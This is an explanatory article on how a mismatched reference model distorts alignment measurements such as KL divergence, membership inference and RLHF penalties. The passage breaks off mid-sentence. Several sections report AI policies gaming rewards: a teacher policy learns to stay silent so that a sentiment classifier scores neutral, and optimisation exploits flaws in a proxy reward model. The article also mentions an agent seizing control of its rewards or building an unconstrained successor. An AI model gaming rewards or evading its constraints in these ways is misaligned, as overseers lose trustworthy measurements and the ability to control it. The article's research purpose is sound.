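# Reference Model Mismatch in Alignment Measurement

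## What is a reference model, and when is it the wrong one?

A reference model is a model that researchers compare with the one they are training or testing, which is called the *target model*. Much of the work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users want, relies on such comparisons. Researchers ask how far training has moved a model from its starting point, whether a benchmark leaked into its training data, or whether it wrote a particular essay, and they can learn little about these questions from one model's output alone. The *actual reference* is whatever they compare the target with, which may be another model or a set of control texts. The *intended reference* is the one the method's argument requires. Often it is available only inside a company, and sometimes it doesn't exist because training it would cost too much. A *reference mismatch*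 is a difference between the actual and intended references that changes the result.

A comparison with a mismatched reference model still produces an ordinary-looking number. Understanding how a language model scores a text helps locate the error in that number.

### Scoring a text with one model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) calculate this for "I want English food" in their textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, using a toy model that predicts each word from only the one before it. The four words have probabilities 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011 and 0.5, and the probability that the sentence ends after "food" is 0.68. The product of all five is 0.000031.

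Products like this soon become too small for a computer to store, so practitioners add logarithms instead. The logarithm of a text's probability is its *log-likelihood*. With natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, the restaurant sentence has a log-likelihood of about −10.4. Longer texts tend to have lower log-likelihoods, so people usually divide by the number of tokens, which gives −2.08 nats per token here. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the negative of that average. For this sentence it is about 8, which means that predicting each word was roughly as hard as picking among eight equally likely ones.

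Perplexity depends on the model as much as on the text. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and ran them on the same test articles. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the previous word 170, and the one that used the previous two words 109. They add that perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, which many pairs of modern models don't have. A low perplexity is also ambiguous, because the text may have been in the training data or may just be the sort that any model predicts well. A reference model is supposed to remove this ambiguity.

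### Scoring a text with two

The *log-ratio score* of a text is its log-likelihood under the target minus its log-likelihood under the reference, or log(q/r) for a target q and a reference r. The score is positive when the text is more probable under the target than under the reference. In a language with only the words red, green and blue, for example, the reference might give each word a probability of 1/3, while the target gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The text "red red red red blue" then has probability 0.0041 under the reference and 0.041 under the target, so its log-ratio score is about 2.3 nats, or 0.46 per token.

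*KL divergence* is the average log-ratio score over texts sampled from the first of the two distributions:

```
KL(q‖r) = average over samples from q of log(q/r)
```

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not a true distance, though people often call it one, because it is not symmetric. In the colour language, KL(q‖r) is 0.46 nats per word and KL(r‖q) is 0.51.

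A tester can use the same ratio to decide which of two distributions produced an observation. A *likelihood-ratio test* divides the observation's probability under one distribution by its probability under the other and compares the result with a threshold. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test detects more true cases at the same rate of false alarms. Their proof assumes that the tester knows both distributions, which is seldom true in practice.

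A test's *false positive rate* is the share of negative cases it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but makes the test miss more real cases. *AUROC* summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. An AUROC near 0.5 can hide the fact that a test is reliable on a few cases. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) studies tests for whether a given example was in a model's training data. The paper describes a hypothetical test that identifies 0.1% of the training examples with certainty and is useless on the rest. If the test guesses on the rest, its AUROC is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5, or about 0.5005, even though it is a complete breach of privacy for the examples it identifies.

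### What the reference represents

References do several different jobs, and the intended reference depends on the job.

One use of a reference model is to anchor training. Suppose a company fine-tunes a customer-service assistant by rewarding helpful answers and subtracting a penalty that grows with the assistant's KL divergence from a fixed copy of the starting model, called the *reference policy*. The safety argument for this penalty requires a reference whose behaviour someone has reason to trust, but the model the company has on hand is its latest checkpoint.

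In other cases the reference is the target model as it would be if it had not been trained on a particular piece of data. A newspaper might suspect that a developer trained on one of its articles. The article's low perplexity under the developer's model would prove little, because news prose is predictable. The newspaper would need to compare that model with the same model trained on everything except the article. Carlini and colleagues could approximate this comparison because their models were small. For most of their datasets, they trained 256 models on random subsets of the data, with each example included in exactly half of the subsets. They then checked whether the target's behavior on an example was closer to that of the models trained on it or the models that weren't. When they used no reference and labeled the 1% of images that a classifier fitted best as training data, they were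 right 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

A reference model can also stand in for a model that only its developer can run. For example, a teacher who pastes an essay into a free detector probably suspects that a commercial chatbot wrote it, but the chatbot's token probabilities are not public. The detector instead scores the essay with a small open model, called a *surrogate model*, in the hope that a chatbot's text scores about the same under a different model.

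A reference model can also represent the "before" state. For example, a researcher downloads a chat model and the base model that the developer published with it, asks both the same medical questions, and attributes any difference in their answers to chat training. This is valid only if chat training started from that base model and nothing else happened in between.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses the language of causal inference to explain the common cause of all these substitutions. The effect of a change in training is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, with the rest of the recipe held fixed. Few can afford to train even one version of the largest models, let alone both. Researchers therefore use smaller models, models that others have published, or comparisons within a single training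 run. Each substitute saves computing power but requires an assumption, and some of these assumptions cannot be tested with the data at hand.

### The error, exactly

For log-ratio scores the cost of a substitution has an exact form. Write q for the target, r* for the intended reference and r for the actual one. Multiplying and dividing q/r by r*, then taking logarithms, gives

```
log(q/r) = log(q/r*) + log(r*/r)
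```

The researcher computes the score log(q/r), which is the sum of the score they wanted, log(q/r*), and an error, log(r*/r). The error does not depend on the target q, so it is the same for every target on a given text. It cancels when the researcher subtracts the scores of two targets on the same text, measured against the same reference.

Averages behave less kindly. Averaging the identity over samples from q gives

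```
KL(q‖r) = KL(q‖r*) + average over samples from q of log(r*/r)
```

and now the target matters again, because the target decides which texts enter the average. The error can come out positive or negative depending on where the target has gone.

A model that answers with a single token, "yes" or "no", illustrates this. The intended reference gives the two answers equal probability, r* = (0.5, 0.5), but the actual reference is r = (0.8, 0.2). Suppose first that training changed nothing, so the target is q = r*. Each "yes" scores log(0.5/0.8) = −0.470 and each "no" scores log(0.5/0.2) = 0.916. The target produces them equally often, so the average is 0.223 nats per token, although the correct value is 0.

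Now suppose training pushed the target to (0.8, 0.2). Its true distance from the intended reference is 0.193 nats per token, but it matches the actual reference, so the measured distance is zero.

| Target (yes, no) | Distance from intended reference | Measured distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.223 | +0.223 |
| (0.661, 0.339) | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.193 | 0 | −0.193 |

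In the middle row, the wrong reference happens to give the right answer, so someone who validated the method on that target alone would conclude that the reference was fine. The outer rows come out in the wrong order, with the unchanged model appearing to have changed the most, even though both targets were compared with the same reference.

Part of this pattern holds for any mismatched reference. If the target is unchanged, the error equals KL(r*‖r), which is positive whenever the two references differ, so the target always looks as if it had moved. The error also has no upper limit. If the actual reference gave "no" a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.2, the unchanged target would show a false distance of 2.76 nats per token.

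### When the error cancels and when it does harm

Most methods compare scores across texts, so whether the mismatch matters depends on how log(r*/r) varies among the texts compared.

If using a different reference from the intended one shifts every text's score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC don't change. But a threshold chosen for the intended reference will be off by the size of the shift, and has to be reset on cases with known answers. A nonzero shift can't be exactly constant over every possible text, because the probabilities under each reference must sum to one, but it can still be close to constant over the few hundred texts in a particular test.

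*Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas, 2021) found a wider class of harmless errors. It analysed likelihood-ratio tests in which the tester's two distributions differ from the two that generate the data. If the tester's distributions are "tilted" versions of the true ones, meaning weighted geometric mixtures of the two, then some threshold makes the mismatched test as good as the correct one, judged by how fast errors become rarer with more data. This is because the mismatched log ratio is the correct log ratio multiplied by one constant and shifted by another, which keeps the cases in the same order as long as the multiplier is positive.

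The error is most harmful when it varies with the label or behaviour under study. Suppose an auditor compares benchmark questions with freshly written ones to find out whether the benchmark leaked into a model's training data. Nothing has leaked, and against the intended reference every question would score 0.1 nats per token. But the actual reference was trained mostly on forum posts. It is 0.2 nats per token worse than the intended one on the benchmark's formal prose and equally good on the chattier new questions, so the benchmark questions score 0.3 and the new ones 0.1. The AUROC is 1, entirely because of the reference. Matched controls, which are texts that resemble the benchmark in everything except possible exposure, are meant to prevent this. If the style difference were reversed, the same reference could hide a real leak. An error that varies from text to text independently of the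 label is less harmful, but it adds scatter and tends to pull the AUROC towards 0.5.

Evidence from automated grading suggests how much of an offset a simple correction can remove. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tests whether each reward model, a model that grades other models' answers, adds a fixed offset for the language of the answer. Subtracting the average offset for each language removes any constant part. After this correction, item difficulty common to all languages accounted for 81.2% of the variance in scores on average. The other 18.8% came from items that scored differently depending on the language, which no single number per language can correct. The experiment has no reference model, but the same arithmetic applies to offsets in a log-ratio score.

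Difference-in-differences, a standard design in social science, relies on errors cancelling out. König and colleagues describe how researchers can use it to study memorisation, by comparing how outcomes change for documents the model trained on with how they change for documents it did not train on. The result is valid if both groups would have followed parallel trends without the training, which means that any error in the comparison must be the same size for both groups.

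A bad reference does not always produce a bad score. Carlini and colleagues tested this by training a target model on one collection of images, CIFAR-10, and its reference models on similar images from another source, ImageNet. As expected, the test identified a smaller share of training examples at low false positive rates. But the AUROC rose a lot, so anyone choosing between references by AUROC would have picked the mismatched one. Carlini and colleagues call the result surprising and do not explain it.

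### Mismatch is not noise

More data reduces sampling error but not the error caused by a mismatched reference model. In the yes/no example with an unchanged target, individual log-ratio scores have a standard deviation of 0.69 nats, so the standard error of their average is about 0.07 after 100 tokens and about 0.007 after 10,000. But the average converges to 0.223 instead of the correct value, zero, so a large sample gives a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value.

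König and colleagues give these problems separate names. They use "statistical validity" for whether an estimate is reliable given the sample, and distinguish it from whether the estimate reflects a real causal effect, carries over to the model of interest, and measures what the research question was about. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) draws a similar distinction mathematically for estimates of a model's failure rate that use other language models as judges. Wrong assumptions about the judges' reliability shift the value the estimate converges to, and sampling variation adds error around that shifted value.

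When a test gives a pass-or-fail result, more data can make the effect of a reference mismatch worse. Suppose a tester must decide whether a string of yes/no tokens came from the correct reference r* = (0.5, 0.5) or from a suspect model q = (0.6, 0.4), and flags the string if its average log-ratio score is above zero. When the score is computed with r*, strings from r* average −0.020, so a long enough one is almost sure to pass. If the tester uses r = (0.8, 0.2) instead, the same strings average +0.203, which is 0.223 higher. Longer strings from r* are then more likely to be flagged, and the false positive rate approaches 100%.

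The theorems of Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas cover this case. With the right distributions, the probability of error shrinks exponentially as observations accumulate. This exponential improvement disappears once the average score of innocent data falls on the wrong side of the threshold. Even a small mismatch can slow the improvement noticeably, because in the worst case the loss in its rate grows with the square root of the mismatch, as measured by a divergence such as KL. Making the reference a hundred times closer by that measure cuts the loss only tenfold. These results assume independent observations, which the tokens of a real text are not, so for language models they indicate how bad the effect can get but can't be used to calculate it.

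### How far the identity reaches

The identity is exact for log-ratio scores, and for averages of them such as KL divergence, provided all three models give the text a nonzero probability. Other comparisons with a reference are only loosely related to these. The main one is the influence estimate, which measures approximately how much a particular training example contributed to a model's behaviour. The ideal comparison is with a model retrained without the example. Influence functions, a common shortcut, avoid retraining by calculating the effect of giving the example slightly less weight. König and colleagues point out that this matches real retraining well for simple models such as linear regression, but that its assumptions fail for frontier models.

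Such an estimate is still, by definition, the true influence plus an error. That error combines the difference between reducing an example's weight and removing it with the approximation error, so it is not a log ratio between two references. It can also depend on the target, so subtracting two targets' estimates for the same example may not cancel it.

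## Does staying close to the reference keep a model close to trusted behaviour?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a text-predicting language model into an assistant that follows instructions. As in the customer-service example, developers penalise the assistant for departing from a reference policy, which is usually only an imitation of the behaviour people trust.

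### How RLHF works

RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have fine-tuned on examples of good answers. A frozen copy of this model typically serves as the reference policy (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*). The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which can score any answer. They usually assume that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores (the Bradley–Terry model). Under this assumption, an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance.

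The developers then train the assistant, now called the *policy*, to maximise

```
average reward − β · KL(policy‖reference)
```

The coefficient β is the price of each nat of departure. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the policy that solves this problem exactly. For a prompt x and an answer y with reward r(x, y), it is

```
optimum(y|x) = reference(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)
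```

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes β·log Z(x) − β·KL(policy‖optimum). The policy affects only the second term, which is zero when the policy equals the optimum and negative otherwise.

RLHF therefore reweights the reference model's answers. Suppose the reference gives an answer a probability of 0.1%, and the answer earns one point more reward than every alternative. The optimal policy gives it 0.7% at β = 0.5 and 96% at β = 0.1. An answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, whatever its reward.

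### The safety argument for the penalty

The penalty is usually meant to stop the policy from drifting into nonsense that scores well. A more ambitious argument is that it also limits harmful behaviour. No reward model captures exactly what people want, so the highest-scoring behaviour may be harmful in ways nobody foresaw. If the reference behaves acceptably, keeping the policy close to it should keep behaviour that is very rare in the reference rare in the policy too.

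KL divergence suits this purpose because it heavily penalises a policy for doing what the reference almost rules out. The total KL allowed limits how often the policy can do such things. If the reference performs an act once in a million times, a policy within 0.1 nats of it can perform the act at most about 1.2% of the time. Within 1 nat the limit is about 9.5%, and a policy allowed 13.8 nats can perform the act every time.

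Other measures of closeness can allow behaviour that KL rules out. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. A 5% limit on it would let the policy perform an act 5% of the time even if the reference never did. Under KL, that policy would be infinitely far from the reference.

### A good imitation is not enough

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, accept this argument when people have reason to trust the reference. They object that the reference only imitates a trusted policy, such as the behaviour of the people who wrote its training data. The argument needs KL(policy‖trusted) to be small. The penalty limits KL(policy‖reference), and training the reference to predict people's behaviour makes KL(trusted‖reference) small. But KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality,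 so KL(policy‖trusted) can be large even when the other two are small.

Suppose the trusted policy never takes a certain action, and the reference model trained to imitate it takes that action 5% of the time. The imitation error is KL(trusted‖reference) = −log 0.95, or 0.051 nats, which looks like a good fit. A policy that copies the reference exactly incurs no penalty, but it also takes the action 5% of the time, so KL(policy‖trusted) is infinite.

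The problem remains when the divergence from the trusted policy is finite. If the trusted policy takes the act once in a million times, the imitation error is still 0.051 nats. The policy that copies the imitator is then 0.49 nats from the trusted one, but its penalty is still zero. A policy allowed to diverge from the imitator by half a nat can take the act about 38% of the time, and one that always takes it has a penalty of only 3.0 nats.

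*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) indicates what it would take to bound KL(imitator‖trusted), the direction that matters for safety. Its imitator mixes the observed frequencies of an expert's actions with a fixed prior. After N visits to a situation with A possible actions, the prior keeps a weight of A/(N + A), and the bound includes that weight times KL(prior‖expert). With 10 actions and 990 visits, the weight is 1%. But if the expert never takes an action that the prior allows, KL(prior‖expert) is infinite, so the bound is infinite however small the weight is. The bound is therefore useful only when the expert sometimes takes every action the prior allows, which limits its value for safety, where the concern is mostly actions that a trusted person would never take.

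### A new situation can make high reward cheap

The 5% example shows that the penalty can miss a harmful act. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about an agent that looks for such cases.

Their imitator is an idealised predictor called *Solomonoff induction*. It takes a weighted average of the predictions of every program that could have produced the trusted people's actions. A program's starting weight halves with each extra bit of length, and Bayes' rule then updates the weights as data arrive. No computer can run this exactly, but Cohen and colleagues use it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction.

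Now suppose something happens for the first time in the agent's history. The theorem covers any level of reward below the maximum. It proves that some policy exceeds that level from then on, while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays below

```
Δ = K(event) + K(reward function) + K(target) + d   bits
```

One bit is 0.69 nats. K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, and d is the fixed length of the code for planning. The target is a number that tells the planning code when to stop searching. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 where its proof multiplies, which leaves the bound true but looser.)

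The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program in the imitator's average and write a second program that behaves identically until the event occurs. After the event, the second program searches for a high-reward policy and follows it.
2. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.
3. Because the event is new, the two programs have predicted every past action identically. No amount of past data could have changed the ratio of their weights.
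4. Summed over all programs, the switching versions hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. After the event, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it.

The log-ratio score of the high-reward policy against the imitator can then never exceed Δ bits, however long the policy runs. This bound does not depend on how well the trusted people behaved. An agent could also copy the imitator until something new happens, using none of its Δ bits, and then use them all.

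If Δ were 100 bits, the switch would add 69 nats once. Averaged over a million tokens, that is 0.00007 nats per token, so anyone who watched only the per-token figure would think the model was almost perfectly close to the reference.

The theorem is weaker for a single short conversation. An allowance of 20 nats is only 29 bits, and code that plans for high reward probably needs many more. Cohen and colleagues call d small but give no value for it. They also assume the agent observes its reward, so adding up the rewards takes very little code. The reward model in ordinary RLHF is a large neural network that the policy never sees, and describing it in full would take billions of bits. The theorem applies best to a long-lived agent that receives rewards as it acts and could gain the most by seizing control of them.

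### Why more imitation data helps so slowly

More data from trusted people makes the imitator better at predicting familiar situations. In the theorem, its only effect is to leave fewer simple events unseen, so that the next new event takes a longer program to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, so it eventually falls below log t, log log t, and any further repeated logarithm of the elapsed time t.

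The proof uses the event "the clock reads T". Most large numbers take many bits to describe, but a few, such as ten to the power of a million, have very short descriptions. However long the agent has run, some such number is still to come. This limits the result's practical relevance, because the next one may be so far off that no real system would last until then. Cohen and colleagues also point to more ordinary novelty, noting that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting road conditions that are missing from their enormous datasets.

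### An experiment in silence

The theorem relies on the fact that a policy can switch to a new pattern and incur the KL divergence for the switch only once. This divergence is easiest to calculate for a policy that always produces the same sequence of tokens, where it equals minus the log of the probability that the reference gives that sequence. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows any sequence with a reference probability of at least 1 in 22,026, and a limit of 20 nats lowers that threshold to 1 in 485 million.

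Repetitive sequences diverge less from the reference than they appear to, because language models assign a high probability to patterns continuing. Suppose a reference gives an empty reply probability 1% at first, 20% after one empty reply, 70% after two and 95% after that. A model that always sends 23 empty replies in a row then diverges from the reference by 7.6 nats, and the first three replies account for 6.6 of them. If the probability stayed at 1%, the divergence would be 106 nats.

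Cohen and colleagues found this pattern in a real model. They used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text, to write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. They then trained a policy to play the teacher, with Mixtral as the reference policy. The policy earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on how positive the reply was according to a small sentiment classifier.

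They first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat of KL but could not find one that worked. When the policy discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. They therefore built a policy with a hard KL budget for the whole conversation, and raised the budget gradually over the first half of training. Three runs had a final budget of 20 nats and four had 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it obtained much less reward than the others.

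With a budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used most of the nats for both changes at the start, after which Mixtral itself continued the pattern. Ten nats were too few for the policy to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used almost all of them to move in that direction.

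Cohen and colleagues asked another model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat policy against base model | base, 88.7% | base, 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy against base model | base, 84.7% | base, 71.0% |
| 20-nat policy against 10-nat policy | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the conversation to 512 tokens and kept the total KL budget the same, which halved the average KL per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. If KL per token measured how strange a policy looks, halving it should have made empty replies less frequent. The researchers advise developers to watch total KL rather than the average per token.

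### What the experiment leaves untested

The experiment supports some premises of the theorem's argument better than others. It gives good evidence that a policy can exploit small probabilities in the reference, and that exploiting simple patterns takes little divergence from it. It doesn't test whether policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple in general. Silence was probably close to the best strategy here, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is simple for reasons other than being near-optimal. The policy also didn't wait for an unprecedented event, and they didn't vary the amount of imitation data.

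The most important claim for reference mismatch is that the policy ended up further from the trusted behaviour than from Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues could not measure this, because nobody knows the probabilities of the process that produced Mixtral's training data. They argue that fewer than 1 in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the true distance probably exceeds 10 nats. This is plausible, but they did not check it against data. Scraped web pages often lose text, so empty turns may be more common in training data than in classrooms. In that case, Mixtral may have imitated its data well, and the mismatch would be between the data and real teachers.

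A cleaner test would use a model with known probabilities as the trusted policy. Researchers could train an imitator on its samples, run RLHF with the imitator as the reference, and measure the resulting model's distance from both.

### Would a different penalty help?

Reward models make errors on answers unlike those they were trained on, and a policy can exploit these errors even under a KL penalty. Wu and colleagues give this as a reason for the recent interest in other divergences. One of these adds a chi-squared term to KL, which grows with the square of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's. If a policy always produces a sequence that has probability 1 in 22,026 under the reference, the KL penalty is 10 nats and the chi-squared term adds 22,025. The added term would therefore penalise a sudden switch to silence far more heavily.

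It would not correct the imitator's errors. Every divergence in this family is zero when the policy equals the reference, so a policy that copies the imitator's 5% error still receives no penalty.

The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* is more hopeful, suggesting that limits on how far a policy moves make language models less prone to the bizarre solutions that game-playing systems found in the 2010s. But several of the algorithms it reviews limit each update relative to the policy just before it. Many small updates can add up to a large change, so these limits don't keep the model close to a fixed reference, as the safety argument requires. One reply adds that KL mostly keeps individual sentences natural, and that a model could still write "long beautiful paragraphs" that conclude in favour of cheating on its task.

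### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose fixing this by changing the reference itself. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the source of their proposal, describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates how likely the trusted person is to take each action. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. These minimums usually sum to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the person to act.

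In the 5% example, suppose the person never takes the act under one plausible model and takes it 5% of the time under another. The minimum probabilities are 0 for the act and 95% for the alternative, so the imitator asks for help the remaining 5% of the time. Any policy that ever takes the act is then infinitely far from the reference.

Cohen and colleagues summarise the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If the true model is in the plausible set, the reference never gives an action more probability than the trusted person does. Dividing by a smaller probability gives a larger ratio, so KL(policy‖reference) is at least as large as KL(policy‖trusted). Limiting KL(policy‖reference), which developers can measure, therefore guarantees the same limit on KL(policy‖trusted), which is the distance they care about.

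The guarantee depends on the true model staying in the plausible set. A threshold α sets how unlikely a model must become before the imitator drops it, and the chance of ever dropping the true model is at most α divided by that model's starting weight. If the starting weight is 0.001, an α of 0.00001 keeps the risk to at most 1%. But Cohen, Hutter and Nanda have no general method for estimating that weight, and they concede that in many settings no available model will match a real person exactly.

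Requests for help become rarer over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite expected sum. With the values above and two possible actions, though, their bound on the sum is about 5 × 10^19, too large to be a useful guarantee in practice. The results were much better in a toy simulation, where the imitator had about half a million candidate models of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client left, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average. Roughly three steps in eight called for a recommendation, and it asked on about 4% of those.

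Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the plausible set, but they hesitate to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because every member might miss the same possibility. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* points to a milder option, although it aims for diversity, not safety. It penalises a weighted average of the KL divergences from several references, and proves that this is equivalent to using their normalised weighted geometric mean as the reference. If one reference gives an act a probability of 5% and another gives it one in a million, the combined reference with equal weights gives it 0.023%. A plain average would give it 2.5%, and the pessimistic minimum would give it one in a million. Combining references helps only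 when they make different mistakes, and models trained on similar web text may make the same ones.

### What caution costs

A pessimistic reference also rules out good actions that the trusted person might never take. In the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader says the plan fails when someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. Another argues that people can often recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when the steps towards it are unlike anything they would do. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They expect their method to allow performance that is "decently superhuman" but short of the best possible.

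*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) does not use a reference policy. Its agent maximises reward almost all the time. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world also allows for a huge loss, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain and a lot to lose by trying anything new. Whenever its predicted reward falls below a fixed threshold, a trusted mentor, either a person or another AI system, takes over.

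Ebtekar and Cohen prove that with a large enough L, the reward-maximising part of the agent never triggers a given simple event before a mentor has done so. They compare this with the central result of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the 2024 paper. Simplicity now helps safety, because the simplest new events are the easiest to guard against. Each extra bit in an event's description doubles the L that the proof requires.

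This agent is not computable either, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. It also treats good and bad novelty alike, so it cannot achieve anything its mentors have never done. They add that it might build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

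## What does a reported KL distance measure?

Researchers also plot answer quality against KL divergence from the reference policy to see how strongly training has optimised a reward and when further optimisation starts to do harm. Two models with the same reported KL can still behave very differently, because the value depends on the reference, the training method and how the software estimates it.

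### The overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation with a synthetic experiment. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, a decline known as *overoptimisation*.

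They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning on the proxy reward, in almost all runs without a KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which involves no training: the initial model writes n answers, and the proxy picks the best. The gold scores followed

```
reinforcement learning:  gold score = d · (a − b · log d)
best-of-n sampling:      gold score = d · (a − b · d)
```

where d is the square root of KL(policy‖initial policy), and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n score peaks at 6.25 nats and is back to zero at 25.

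Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods. A policy that switches to British spelling moves away from the reference without gaining any reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot.

Where harm begins also depends on the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy reward model and K is the KL budget. Beyond about log M nats, more KL brings no more gain, so five hundred times as much data extends the useful budget by only about 6.2 nats. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score followed √log M closely, though log M fitted about as well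 for the smallest proxy.

### Best-of-16 and its 1.84 nats

For best-of-n, researchers usually calculate KL from the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, this is ln 16 − 15/16 = 1.84 nats.

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the reference's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-n returns that answer n·u^(n−1) times as often as the reference does, so its log-ratio score is ln n + (n − 1)·ln u. The average of ln u over the answers best-of-n returns is −1/n, so the average log-ratio score is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation assumes that each answer is very rare and no two answers tie.

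Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) that the formula is only an upper bound on the true KL. Their counterexample is a reference model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-16 almost always returns the better one, and the true KL is 0.69 nats. The true KL can't exceed ln 2 for any n, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also proved that the formula overstates KL by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the reference's most likely answer. For best-of-16, the overstatement is at most 0.01 nats if no answer has a probability above 1 in 48,000. This condition should hold easily for long essays but doesn't hold for yes/no answers.

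Even when the formula is accurate, it does not depend on the reference. Suppose one reference writes manipulative answers 1% of the time and another does so 10% of the time, and the proxy scores these answers highest. Best-of-16 returns a manipulative answer 15% of the time with the first reference and 81% with the second, although both policies are 1.84 nats from their references. KL measures how much the method has reweighted the reference's answers, but the resulting policy's behavior also depends on what those answers were.

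### Similar KL, different outcomes

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained models from the open Pythia family to write summaries, at sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Their main objective had no reference policy. It rewarded the model for unpredictable answers (high entropy) instead, by maximising the average of

```
reward − (β / answer length) · log policy(answer)
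```

They still measured KL from the fine-tuned starting model. In the 1B and 6.9B models, KL grew steadily without an immediate collapse. In the 2.8B model, similar KL values coincided with severe overoptimisation, and no setting they tried beat the starting model.

Çağatan and Akgün also trained with the usual KL-penalised objective, and well-tuned runs stayed stable even at a learning rate ten times higher. Their explanation for the difference is that the KL penalty grows when a policy drifts and pulls it back, whereas the entropy term increases the reward for any answer that the policy has made less likely.

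Çağatan and Akgün conclude that how much KL a model can tolerate depends on the model. Gao and colleagues had found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, but they optimised the proxy reward alone and tested only those two sizes. The Pythia evidence is also limited, because Çağatan and Akgün did one run per setting, and they acknowledge that chance may partly explain why the middle size did worst.

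### When the reference moves

Some developers replace the reference during training. In the long runs in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the KL term came to dominate the loss and the policy almost stopped changing, so the developers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar scheme for keeping each change small.

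A reset to the current policy returns the KL reading to zero without changing the model. Suppose the original reference gives an answer a probability of 1%, and the answer earns one point more than every alternative. The developers train to the optimum with β = 0.5, reset the reference, and repeat:

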